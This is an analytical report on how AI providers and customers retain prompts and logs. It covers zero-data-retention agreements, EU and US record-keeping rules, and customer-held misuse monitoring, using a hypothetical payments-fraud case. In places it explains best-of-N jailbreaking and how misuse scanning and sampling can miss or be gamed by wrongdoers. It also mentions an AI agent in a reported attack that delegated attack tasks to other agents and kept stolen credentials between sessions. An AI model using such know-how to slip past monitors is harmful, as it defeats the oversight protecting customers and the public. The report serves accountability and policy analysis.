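Providers usually set a default retention period of 30 days for requests that a customer's own software sends to a model. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and the results of automated safety checks, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* to delete data within 30 days, also with exceptions.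 For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log prompts that its safety classifiers flag as suspicious, while for some powerful models from other companies it logs every prompt and response.

Thirty days has also become a minimum in some cases. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers must accept 30-day retention to use the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception. For many other models, customers can negotiate contracts with a retention period of zero.

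The periods for other kinds of record are often much longer:

| Record | Standard period |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI: saved conversations and agents on its developer platform | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic: prompts and outputs sent through its developer platform | Deleted within 30 days |
| Anthropic: content flagged as breaking its usage policy | Up to 2 years |
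| Anthropic: safety classifiers' scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic: data submitted with user feedback | 5 years |
| Anthropic: transcripts of agents that it hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic: business users' Claude Code and Cowork sessions on their own machines | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period |
| Google Cloud: flagged prompts to most Google models | Up to 90 days |
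| Google Cloud: all use of other companies' "Advanced AI" models | Up to 30 days |

A company's chance of finding the clerk's instruction therefore depends heavily on which product he used. If the company had built its own agent on a provider's developer platform and kept no copy, the provider would probably have deleted the text by 1 April. If the clerk had used a desktop agent under a business account with Anthropic's default settings, the transcript could survive until 2032.

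How long ordinary chats last is less predictable. On Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a period. But Anthropic says a user can delete a chat before that period ends, and the chat is then removed from its back-end systems within 30 days. A clerk who deleted his conversation on the afternoon of 2 March could have made it unrecoverable by the start of April. An employer choosing a product should therefore ask who can delete the records as well as how long they last. It may also be able to change the default, since OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says qualifying organisations can control the period.

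The two-year period for flagged content helps with late discovery only if a classifier flagged the chat at the time. An honest payments clerk might type "Change Hartwell's bank details to the ones in this letter", so a classifier would be unlikely to flag it. These longer periods are better suited to requests that look harmful in themselves, such as attempts to write malicious software. Once the text has been deleted, a surviving score can show that a chat was classified as breaking the rules, but not what the user asked for.

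### Legal minimums for AI logs

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main logging duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Under Article 19, a system's "provider" must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which may be a software firm using another company's model. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for "deployers", who are usually the customers (European Commission, *Article 26*).

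These duties might not produce the evidence an investigator wants. Article 12 is mainly about detecting risks and monitoring how the system works. It lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and these include the identity of the people who verified a match. It does not explicitly require other high-risk systems to record who gave an instruction. Both six-month duties also cover only logs under the company's control, so a customer whose supplier holds the logs may have nothing to keep.

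The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended text on EUR-Lex keeps the logging articles unchanged. It also exempts most systems already in use before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

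The clerk's agent may never come under these rules. The Act's high-risk category mainly covers AI in regulated products and a list of sensitive uses. The list includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that edits suppliers' bank details doesn't obviously fall under any of these, though the same software could if the company used it to screen job applicants. The agent is also unlikely to count as a safety component of a product, because the amendment excludes systems used solely for convenience, automation or user assistance where safety isn't involved.

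This is strange for accountability, because logs from an agent that sorts CVs must be kept for six months, while logs from one that can empty a company's bank account may have no statutory minimum. The difference is probably deliberate, because the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than companies' money. Six months would often be too short for fraud anyway, since only a third of the cases in ACFE's survey came to light that quickly.

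### Data protection as a ceiling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits how long organisations may keep records. Under its storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), they may keep personal data in a form that identifies people for no longer than they need it for their stated purposes. A log that names clerk-0417 is personal data, and so is one that replaces his name with a code his employer can look up.

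The GDPR does not set a specific retention period, so the company has to choose one and be able to defend it. "Investigating disputed payments" could justify keeping payment instructions for a year or more, especially with evidence of how long payment fraud takes to surface. The same evidence would not justify keeping the clerk's requests to reword an email or his questions about a rash. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, but that exception would be hard to apply to every employee's conversations, kept in case a dispute arises.

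The two laws can apply to the same log. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the AI Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. But Article 26(6) allows other laws, particularly data-protection law, to set different rules, and the 2026 amendment restates that data-protection law applies to personal data handled under the Act. The sensible reading is that keeping a high-risk system's logs for six months is normally acceptable, and keeping them longer needs its own justification. The baseline doesn't apply to an ordinary office agent, so its owner has to justify the whole period.

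### A stricter rule for brokers

Some industries have had much longer retention requirements since before anyone used AI. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves) must keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, and keep them easily accessible for the first two. Some other records, such as ledgers, must be kept for six years.

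The rule seems plainly to cover an email that a broker's AI agent sends to a client about a trade. It is less clear whether it covers an employee's prompt asking a model to draft such an email, because the rule was written with communications between people in mind. A cautious firm might keep both. The duty to keep records falls on the broker, so the broker is not in breach if a provider deletes its own copy after 30 days, as long as the broker has kept one.

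US regulators enforce these rules, and since 2021 they have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep business messages that staff sent through private channels such as WhatsApp. They did not have to prove that any message concealed a fraud. The fines give firms a strong reason to keep records, but they don't show that three years is the right length. Based on the insider-fraud figures, three years would cover about 87 per cent of cases from beginning to end, though fraud in brokerage firms may follow a different pattern.

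### The case for short periods

The simplest argument for deleting records early is that deleted records can't be stolen. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories. A leak like this exposes more conversations the longer a company keeps its logs.

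Shorter retention helps less if the intruder stays, because he can copy new sessions as they arrive. The median espionage intrusion lasts 122 days. At 10,000 sessions a day, an intruder who stayed that long could take about 1.5 million sessions from a company that keeps records for 30 days and 4.9 million from one that keeps them for a year. The shorter period still cuts the number stolen to about a third, compared with about a twelfth if he took only the records already stored when he broke in.

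Self-censorship is harder to measure. Some of the best evidence comes from reactions to government surveillance. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance became public. Views fell sharply and then continued on a lower trend. The drop is worrying because reading an encyclopaedia article is lawful and usually harmless. People reveal much more to chatbots than they do by reading Wikipedia, so the effect could well be larger for chatbots.

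But Penney studied a burst of news about surveillance, not a change in how long anyone kept records. People may react to being recorded and pay little attention to whether the record lasts 30 days or 365. If so, a shorter period would do little for candour unless users knew about it and believed it. An experiment that told similar users about different retention periods and compared what they asked would be more informative. It would also need to distinguish useful questions that people stopped asking from harmful ones.

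Companies can also find new uses for the records they keep. For example, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that if users of its consumer products allow their chats to help improve its models, Anthropic may keep the data in de-identified form for up to five years. This applies to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes. Users can change their minds about future training, but Anthropic cannot remove their data from models it has already trained. Business customers' data has separate terms. Deleting records prevents new uses more reliably than promising to limit them, because a company can later change its promise.

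A short period doesn't always hold, because a court can suspend deletion. It does limit what is left to preserve when the order arrives.

### The case for long periods

Late discovery is the best-supported argument for keeping records longer. With a median delay of 12 months, records kept for 30 days would still exist at discovery in about one case in seventeen. Long retention can also protect an honest clerk whose agent followed a planted instruction. He would need the log to clear his name, but he could not know that on 2 March.

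The argument from deterrence is plausible but has weaker support. A clerk who knows his instruction will be kept on file for three years has more to fear than one who knows it will be deleted after a month. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment, and longer retention should make a late investigation more likely to succeed. ACFE suggests that better detection may deter future misconduct by making people expect to be caught, but its survey of past cases cannot test this.

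*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 restaurants whose owners adopted software that looked for signs of theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behaviour rather than because the restaurants replaced them. The restaurants adopted the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it.

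That is good evidence that monitoring can deter employees, but the software looked for suspicious transactions and reported them to managers. A log that nobody reads until something goes wrong is a much weaker deterrent. Neither this study nor the fraud survey tested whether people behave better when a company keeps the same log for a year instead of a month. A company that extends its retention period mainly to deter fraud is therefore guessing that it will work. There is reasonable data to support extending it to investigate problems discovered late.

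### Different periods for different actions

The formula depends only on the ratio of R to m, so finding wrongs sooner works as well as keeping records longer. If a company halves its median delay, 90 days of records will cover as many wrongs as 180 did before, and the company will store half as many records. ACFE found that active methods, such as monitoring and reconciling accounts, can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as waiting for a call from the police. In the payments case, if somebody had phoned Hartwell in the week after the change, on a number the company already had, the company would probably have discovered the fraud before even 30-day records were deleted.

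A company can also keep different records for different periods. Suppose that 200 of its employees' 10,000 daily sessions change bank details or make payments. It could keep those for three years and everything else for 90 days. It would then hold about 1.1 million sessions, compared with 1.8 million if it kept everything for 180 days. If payment fraud takes a median of 12 months to discover, the share discovered before the records are deleted would rise from 29 to 88 per cent.

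Software can easily do this sorting because the log already shows which tool the agent called, so it doesn't have to decide whether the clerk's request was suspicious, as a safety classifier would. The record kept longer could contain the instruction, the approvals and the details of the change, but not the clerk's other activity that day. This should also be easier to justify under the GDPR, since the company can give a specific reason for each retention period.

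The scheme would miss wrongs that involve no consequential tool. An employee who uses a chatbot to write threatening letters, or who pastes a trade secret into it, leaves a record that looks like ordinary conversation and is deleted after 90 days. A company worried about such cases could lengthen the general period, but it would then keep everyone's conversations to catch a few people. That does not seem worthwhile for most offices, though a bank or a defence contractor might reasonably disagree.

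To keep payment records for three years, the company will usually need its own copy, since the provider may erase prompts after 30 days. That copy needs to be stored where the clerk can't delete it.

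## Zero-data-retention agreements and the records they leave

Some customers ask for a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement because they want the provider to keep no copy of their content. The provider's computers still have to process each request to answer it, and its safety software normally scans the text too. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also promises that staff cannot review the content and that the company won't train models on it unless the customer opts in.

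The provider has to approve each customer for ZDR. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation in a company's account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* notes that OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to people on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic also excludes its consumer plans, along with the ordinary chat windows of its business plans. So ZDR mainly covers requests that a customer's own software sends to a model, plus some uses of coding agents. Employees can also lose this coverage by accident, because Anthropic does not apply an employer's ZDR terms when a developer signs in to the coding agent Claude Code with a personal account.

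### Why banks, hospitals and law firms ask for it

A law firm that sends a client's papers to a provider has to trust the provider's security and its staff. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes a promise not to train on a customer's data from a promise not to keep it. Only the second helps if a thief breaks into the provider's systems or a court demands the records. When a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in 2025, OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

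Regulated companies also have obligations to their own clients. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of these companies work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If another company starts to hold such data, the regulated company may have to notify all its customers and amend contracts.

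The law often requires less than ZDR. For US health data, Anthropic offers a separate arrangement that allows storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and it tells hospitals that they do not also need ZDR. The GDPR covers only personal data and limits its storage rather than forbidding it, so *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) seems to go too far in reporting that storing proprietary data with the provider violates the GDPR. For many customers, ZDR is probably the simplest way to meet their obligations rather than the only lawful one.

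### One request, step by step

Suppose the clerk's employer has a ZDR agreement and runs its own payments agent, which sends requests to the provider's model. The agent usually needs several requests to finish one task. Since the provider stores nothing between requests, the agent's software has to resend the conversation so far with each one.

| Step | What happens to the content | What remains, and who has it |
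|---|---|---|
| The clerk types his instruction | The company's software adds it to the conversation | Sign-in records and whatever else the company logs |
| The agent sends a request | The provider processes the instruction and the attached letter, and safety classifiers scan them | The classifiers' results, if the provider is Anthropic |
| The model replies with a call to the ledger | The provider returns the reply and discards the text | Account, usage and billing data, with the provider |
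| The agent changes the bank details | The company's software carries out the call | The ledger entry, with whoever runs the ledger |
| The agent tells the clerk it has finished | The provider processes and discards another request | Whatever the company logs |

Some technical data lasts slightly longer. OpenAI may store the model's intermediate calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work on a long prompt. They would be gone by the time a company discovered its loss 80 days later.

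A customer that uses the model through a cloud company has to check that company's terms too. Anthropic's retention terms don't apply on Amazon Bedrock or on the version of the service that Google manages, because the cloud company processes the data.

### What the provider may keep anyway

Both providers make an exception for legal duties. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even for ZDR customers, it scans uploaded images and files and retains images for human review if its classifier flags them.

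Anthropic's exception for misuse is broader, because its two-year retention period for flagged content applies even under ZDR. It also keeps its safety classifiers' results, whether or not it keeps the text. OpenAI instead reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. In some cases it would then keep their content in encrypted logs that its staff can read only if the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people read it. Because OpenAI has to give notice first, withdrawing ZDR would not recover anything the customer had already sent.

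The exceptions most likely to surprise a customer come from features that can't work without storage:

| Feature | What the provider keeps under ZDR |
|---|---|
| Files uploaded for reuse | The files, until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Batches (many requests submitted together for later processing) | Anthropic: stored for 29 days. OpenAI: until deleted |
| Running code on Anthropic's servers | Data from the session, for up to 30 days |
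| Agents hosted by the provider | The stored sessions, until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI's background mode, for slow requests | The response, for about ten minutes |
| Anthropic's structured outputs, which follow a set format | The format but not the content, for up to 24 hours after its last use |

Anthropic warns customers with zero-data-retention agreements not to rely on its system to block features that store data. A programmer who submits a month of payment queries as a batch may leave records with the company for 29 days despite the agreement. An investigator should ask which features the customer's software used before concluding that the provider has no records. Web searches and outside tools can also leave copies with other companies.

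The exception for hosted agents matters most for accountability. A customer that wants an agent under ZDR must usually run the agent's software itself, and that software handles everything an investigator would want to see.

### The payments case with and without the customer's log

A ZDR agreement restricts the provider, so the customer can still log everything or nothing. Logging is technically easy because the agent's software already holds the conversation to send it back with each request. Anthropic also lets customers export traces to a monitoring service of their choice, which applies its own retention period.

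Turning on ZDR can leave a customer without records it expected to have. Anthropic's six-year archive of business users' desktop sessions, for example, leaves out local sessions under ZDR, so the employer would have to collect those transcripts some other way.

In the payments case, the employer's position on 21 May would depend almost entirely on its own log:

| What it has to show | With its own log | Without one |
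|---|---|---|
| The action happened | The ledger and the log agree | The ledger shows it |
| An AI system took it | The log names the agent | Unclear, unless the ledger identifies agents |
| The clerk's account gave the instruction | The log has his message and account | Sign-in records show only that he was active |
| The clerk controlled the account | Hardware key and phone confirmation | The same, if the sign-in system keeps its own records |
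| Nobody altered the record | The employer must prove it without a provider's copy | There is no conversation to check |
| The record still exists | Yes, if the employer kept it for more than 80 days | No |

Without a log, the provider's remaining data would add very little. Suppose 40 employees use the agent through one API key, and the agent sends 30 requests an hour for each of them. The provider would process about 20 requests from the company in the minute when the bank details changed. Even exact request times would not show which request came from the clerk's task, and the safety classifiers would probably not have flagged it.

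ZDR would not have caused this failure, because a provider's ordinary 30-day copy would also have been gone by 21 May. Most insider frauds also come to light after such a copy has been deleted, so an employer worried about its own staff loses little by choosing ZDR if it keeps its own records. But when a problem is discovered quickly, the employer has no independent copy to compare with its log, which could matter if the clerk accuses it of editing the log.

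### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for approved partners, a less restricted version called Claude Mythos 5. It required 30-day data retention for both on every platform that offered them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, which lists the models under this rule, included no exception for zero data retention (ZDR) at the time. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode existing ZDR agreements. Customers could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn on retention wherever they wanted to use the new ones.

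Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the main reason, which is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each version had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, 300 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of:

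```
1 − (1 − 0.005)^300 ≈ 78%
```

A system that checks each request separately cannot detect that a prompt is the three-hundredth version of the same one. Anthropic gave espionage and data extortion as larger examples of misuse that such a system can miss. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reports that Anthropic also expected the retained data to help it reduce false alarms.

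Classifier results might reveal a crude version of this attack even without the text, because 300 flags on one account in an afternoon are suspicious. The argument for keeping the text is stronger when each step looks innocent. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

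Another of Anthropic's reasons was its customers' own security. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, highlights stolen accounts and API keys that attackers used against the customers who owned them. Anthropic said it had caught several such attacks only by examining many requests over time. This is direct evidence that retention can help, although we can't tell from "several" how many attacks Anthropic caught without it.

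Many customers were unconvinced. On 10 June, Babu reported for Reuters, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 over concerns about customer data and confidential information while its lawyers studied the new terms. The Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was selling the same model to its own customers at the time. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because that would have exposed its private questions to retention. The foundation objected because a test loses its value if the questions leak, not because of privacy law.

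*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an unnamed adviser to companies who described an "almost allergic reaction" and said that the industry had totally rejected the retention rule. Anthropic gives a milder account, saying that the companies it consulted generally understood the security benefit but that many, especially in regulated industries, found retention hard to accept. Both sources have an interest in the matter, and neither says how many customers stayed away. Some executives also feared that providers would learn their trade secrets and build competing products. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not train on business customers' data without permission.

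An unrelated US export-control order interrupted the dispute. It restricted access by people who were not US nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June. In *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, Willing (2026) quotes the head of an identity-security company, who says that a complete shutdown was the only way to comply because "we don't actually know who's using a model". His company sells a remedy, but the remark does show a limit of the 30-day rule, because a provider can have every word of a conversation without knowing who typed it. Lutkus (2026) notes in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that access returned on 1 July with the rule still in place.

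In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule posed a real commercial risk, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It expected the requirement to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". On 19 August, OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero data retention for its most capable models. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure.

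Anthropic confirmed the plan at the start of September and temporarily brought back ZDR for eligible customers until its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready for them. The November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a 30-day minimum by default and adds Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list, so news reports that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement overstated the change. Eligible customers can use the temporary option with the Fable models for their own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Customers who qualify for neither the temporary option nor the new system must accept 30-day retention by Anthropic or their cloud company, or use an older model.

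### Does ZDR protect wrongdoers?

ZDR is most useful to a wrongdoer who controls the customer. The clerk's employer wants evidence because it lost money, but a company whose managers use an AI system to write fraudulent invoices would rather have none. By getting a ZDR agreement and keeping no log of its own, such a company could ensure that neither it nor the provider had the conversations when its victims went to court. OpenAI's published terms make the customer responsible for its users' conduct but don't require it to record what those users do. The extra requirements that approved customers accept may include keeping such records.

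The provider's approval process keeps out some offenders, such as a fraudster who opens a personal account under an invented name. It is less effective against those who reach the model through an approved customer's software. A software company that has a zero-data-retention agreement and offers a chatbot to the public may know only its users' email addresses.

The counterargument is that the provider is badly placed to hold individuals to account. In the payments case, it might see only one API key for the whole company. The employer knows who the clerk is, what he was allowed to do and whether he needed a second approval, and it can discipline him. It can also keep payment records longer than other records, which a provider can't do if it applies one rule to all its customers. Moving the records to the employer also avoids storing many companies' secrets in one place.

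For misconduct by employees, that argument is convincing as long as the employer keeps a log. It is weaker when the customer harms outsiders. One remedy would be to make ZDR conditional on the customer keeping its own attributable log for a fixed period. The provider still wouldn't hold the text, and a court could examine the customer's log. But small companies would have to secure a sensitive archive, and some would do it badly.

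Stolen API keys are the hardest case for ZDR. A thief can send requests straight to the provider without using the customer's software, so even a customer that logs everything its staff do will have no record of them. If the provider keeps no record either, only the thief may have a copy of the conversation. The customer might notice a larger bill, but couldn't tell from it what the thief was trying to do. Anthropic's case for retention is strongest here, because the customer it wants to protect would otherwise have no evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both now propose to scan content stored under the customer's control, OpenAI through a system called Private Safety Processing.

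### Models on a company's own hardware

A company can avoid a provider's terms by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers. No provider then has classifier results, account details or billing records for that use, and nobody outside the company can flag misuse or close an account.

Forlini reports growing corporate interest in this approach, often called "sovereign AI", though her evidence is mostly comments from executives and advisers, not figures on how many companies have switched. Ashish Nagar, who runs an AI company, told Willing that businesses shouldn't depend on a public provider for critical work because it can cut them off at any time. He advised them to use a partner's purpose-built models or develop their own, but his company sells purpose-built models and so stands to gain from that advice. Rob Gregory, the security chief of the advisory company Optiv, described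 the choice to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". Running a model in-house takes more expertise, and the model may not match the best ones in areas such as coding and financial analysis.

Self-hosting can give a careful company better records than ZDR. If every request has to pass through a server that the company runs, the server can log them all, including any that a thief sends with a stolen key. The company can also require each employee to sign in individually, so that the log identifies the employee and not just a shared key. But a careless company will have even fewer records than it would under ZDR, because it has no provider to ask for even an account record.

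Individuals can do the same on a smaller scale. Forlini notes that an ordinary mini PC can run some small open models, though not the most advanced ones. Nobody has to approve the user, and neither a ZDR contract nor a 30-day rule applies. Stricter retention by providers could push some wrongdoers towards local models, along with companies that only wanted to protect their clients' papers. Local software can still leave traces, as the transcripts on OpenClaw users' machines show. If the clerk had run such an agent on his own laptop, the ledger would still record the change of bank details, but the only copy of his instruction might be on that laptop. He would have had 80 days to delete it.

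## Looking for misuse in logs that the customer holds

Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer customer-held monitoring, a compromise between ordinary ZDR and Anthropic's 30-day rule. The customer stores the conversations, and the provider's automated systems scan them for misuse, including misuse spread over many requests.

Both companies mainly look for serious misuse such as cyberattacks, and neither built its system to help employers discipline staff. But someone receives a warning while the conversations still exist, which could be very useful for accountability because many records disappear before anyone knows to look for them.

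### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026, after working on the design with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that it had entered public beta. The next day Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, described how the beta works. Together with Anthropic's announcement, her account gives these steps:

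1. A user's software sends a request, and the model answers it. Safety classifiers check that request by itself, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
2. The prompt and the response go into storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer decides who may open the files and can encrypt them with its own keys.
3. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic, meaning the most recent stretch of it, for patterns across sessions and accounts.
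4. If they find one, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect it from storage or feed it into the monitoring software it already uses.
5. The team looks into the matter and decides what to do.

Pogorelec illustrates the purpose of the third step with an operation against about 50 organisations, described in Anthropic's September threat report. One AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

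Anthropic does not run the scan on Amazon Bedrock or on the version of the service that Google manages. There, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stays in its environment. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that eligible customers will have zero data retention until 31 December 2026, and that their data will then be kept for up to 30 days for automated scanning. It describes customer-held storage and keys as planned.

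It is less clear how long the customer must keep the conversations. The Stack reported in September that customers would store them under their own retention policies, while Reuters had earlier described a plan for customers to hold the same 30 days of data that Anthropic would otherwise hold. Both could be right if 30 days is a minimum. Being able to keep the conversations longer would help a company worried about fraud, since most insider fraud takes far more than a month to surface.

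### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system on 19 August 2026 and promised a rollout and a technical white paper in September. The rollout to API customers began in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's developer documentation now cites the white paper and lists the system as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

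Convective summarises OpenAI's guide for these customers, and the steps differ from Anthropic's in ways that matter to an investigator:

1. A safety classifier refers a request for closer examination, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner.
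3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record, but no copy of the text.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
5. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, and can use them to decide whether to take action against the customer.

On this account, the customer's storage holds a selection of its traffic and not a complete log. Suppose that the sampling policy picks one request in a hundred, and that the clerk's agent needs five requests to change the bank details. The agent resends the conversation each time, so any of the five would include his instruction. If no classifier refers them, the chance that the system stores at least one is:

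```
1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%
```

Even that copy would expire on 1 April, before 21 May. A customer that wants an audit trail therefore still has to build one. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, similarly quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that the system is a way to detect abuse while protecting privacy, that it is not a forensic record, and that OpenAI never said it was.

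### Who can do what

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the content | The customer | The customer |
| Holds the encryption keys | The customer, if it turns this on | The customer, if it turns this on |
| Runs the scan | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | OpenAI |
| Sees the alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
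| Has staff who can read the content | The customer | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Can discipline a user | The customer | The customer |
| Can cut off the customer | Anthropic, using what it knows without the content | OpenAI, using the category and severity |

The table describes the versions with customer-held storage. It leaves out Private Retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI may keep encrypted logs itself if it withdraws ZDR from a customer.

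For the last row, Anthropic's announcement says that flags go directly to the customer and doesn't mention sending Anthropic a copy. But under ZDR agreements generally, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. It presumably still has those results for single requests under EFS, even if only the customer learns what the scan found across many requests.

Anthropic's September announcement also listed customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, which suggests that a customer could choose the first two and still let Anthropic's staff review flagged content. In November, Pogorelec reported that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations, so customers may no longer have that choice.

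### A rogue employee

Suppose a programmer at the clerk's company uses an AI coding agent to look for a way into a competitor's network. He spreads the work over three weeks, and each request looks like ordinary research. Under EFS, the scan could connect the requests and send the company a Safety Case. The security team would then read the stored conversations and check whether he had a legitimate reason, such as a contract to test that network.

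The employer is in a good position to hold the employee to account because it has the conversations, knows its own rules and can dismiss him. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that advised on the design, describes the division of labour in Anthropic's announcement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The employer still needs its own sign-in records to link an account to a person. If 40 programmers shared an API key, a Safety Case about that key would not show which of them was responsible.

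Early alerts also make a short retention period much less of a problem. If half of all alerts arrive within a week of the misuse, the earlier formula implies that records kept for 30 days will still exist when the alert arrives in about 95 per cent of cases. For insider fraud with a median delay of 12 months, the figure was 6 per cent.

That improvement applies only to misuse the scan looks for. Anthropic's examples are attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and signs that an outsider has obtained a customer's keys or passwords. The payments clerk typed one ordinary sentence, so there is no pattern across sessions to find. EFS would probably never send an alert about him, although the stored conversation would settle the matter if his employer had kept it for 80 days.

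According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now also has to provide staff to review the alerts. A large bank already has people who do this for other insider risks, but a company of 50 people may have one IT administrator, who may be the one misusing the agent. Such a company would do well to send the alerts to somebody who can't edit the stored conversations, such as its finance director or an outside accountant.

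### A stolen key

Under ordinary ZDR, a thief with a stolen API key may be the only person with a copy of the conversation. EFS largely fixes this by storing the thief's prompts with the customer's other logs and scanning them for signs of theft. Because the customer is the victim, it has a strong reason to read any alert, cancel the key and find out what the thief did with it.

Private Safety Processing is somewhat weaker as a record, because it stores the thief's requests only if a classifier or the sampling policy selects them. But it may let OpenAI stop the thief sooner. If the alert arrives on a Friday night and nobody at the customer reads it until Monday, OpenAI can act on the category and severity in the meantime. However, suspending a stolen account can also shut out the honest employees who depend on it.

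Neither system identifies the thief. The conversations might show what he wanted, and perhaps include a name or server address he typed. The provider's records of network addresses and session times may also help. The police would still have to find him through an ordinary investigation, but they would have better evidence than a larger bill.

### When the customer's managers are the wrongdoers

Suppose that the programmer's managers told him to break into the competitor's network. The Safety Case goes to the company, and the managers can tell the security team to close it. The managers also control the conversations, which are the best evidence of what they did. They can learn from the alerts which activities the scan notices, and find other ways to do them.

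This is a poor arrangement for accountability in Bovens's sense, because the actor and the forum are the same. The competitor doesn't know that an alert exists. EFS is still a little better than ordinary ZDR, because somebody at the company has seen the alert. A security analyst who was told to ignore an alert could later testify about it, and the managers would find it harder to say they knew nothing.

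OpenAI's system has the advantage here, because someone outside the customer's company learns that something is wrong. Gogia describes the customer as holding the case and the vendor as holding the alert. An alert that OpenAI keeps might amount to "cyber misuse, high severity". With only that information, OpenAI could respond in several ways.

The most obvious response is to cut the customer off. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break its rules may lose access or face other penalties. Losing access stops the customer from using OpenAI's models for further attacks, but its managers can move to another provider or run an open model on their own hardware. The competitor gets no compensation, and nobody finds out which manager gave the order.

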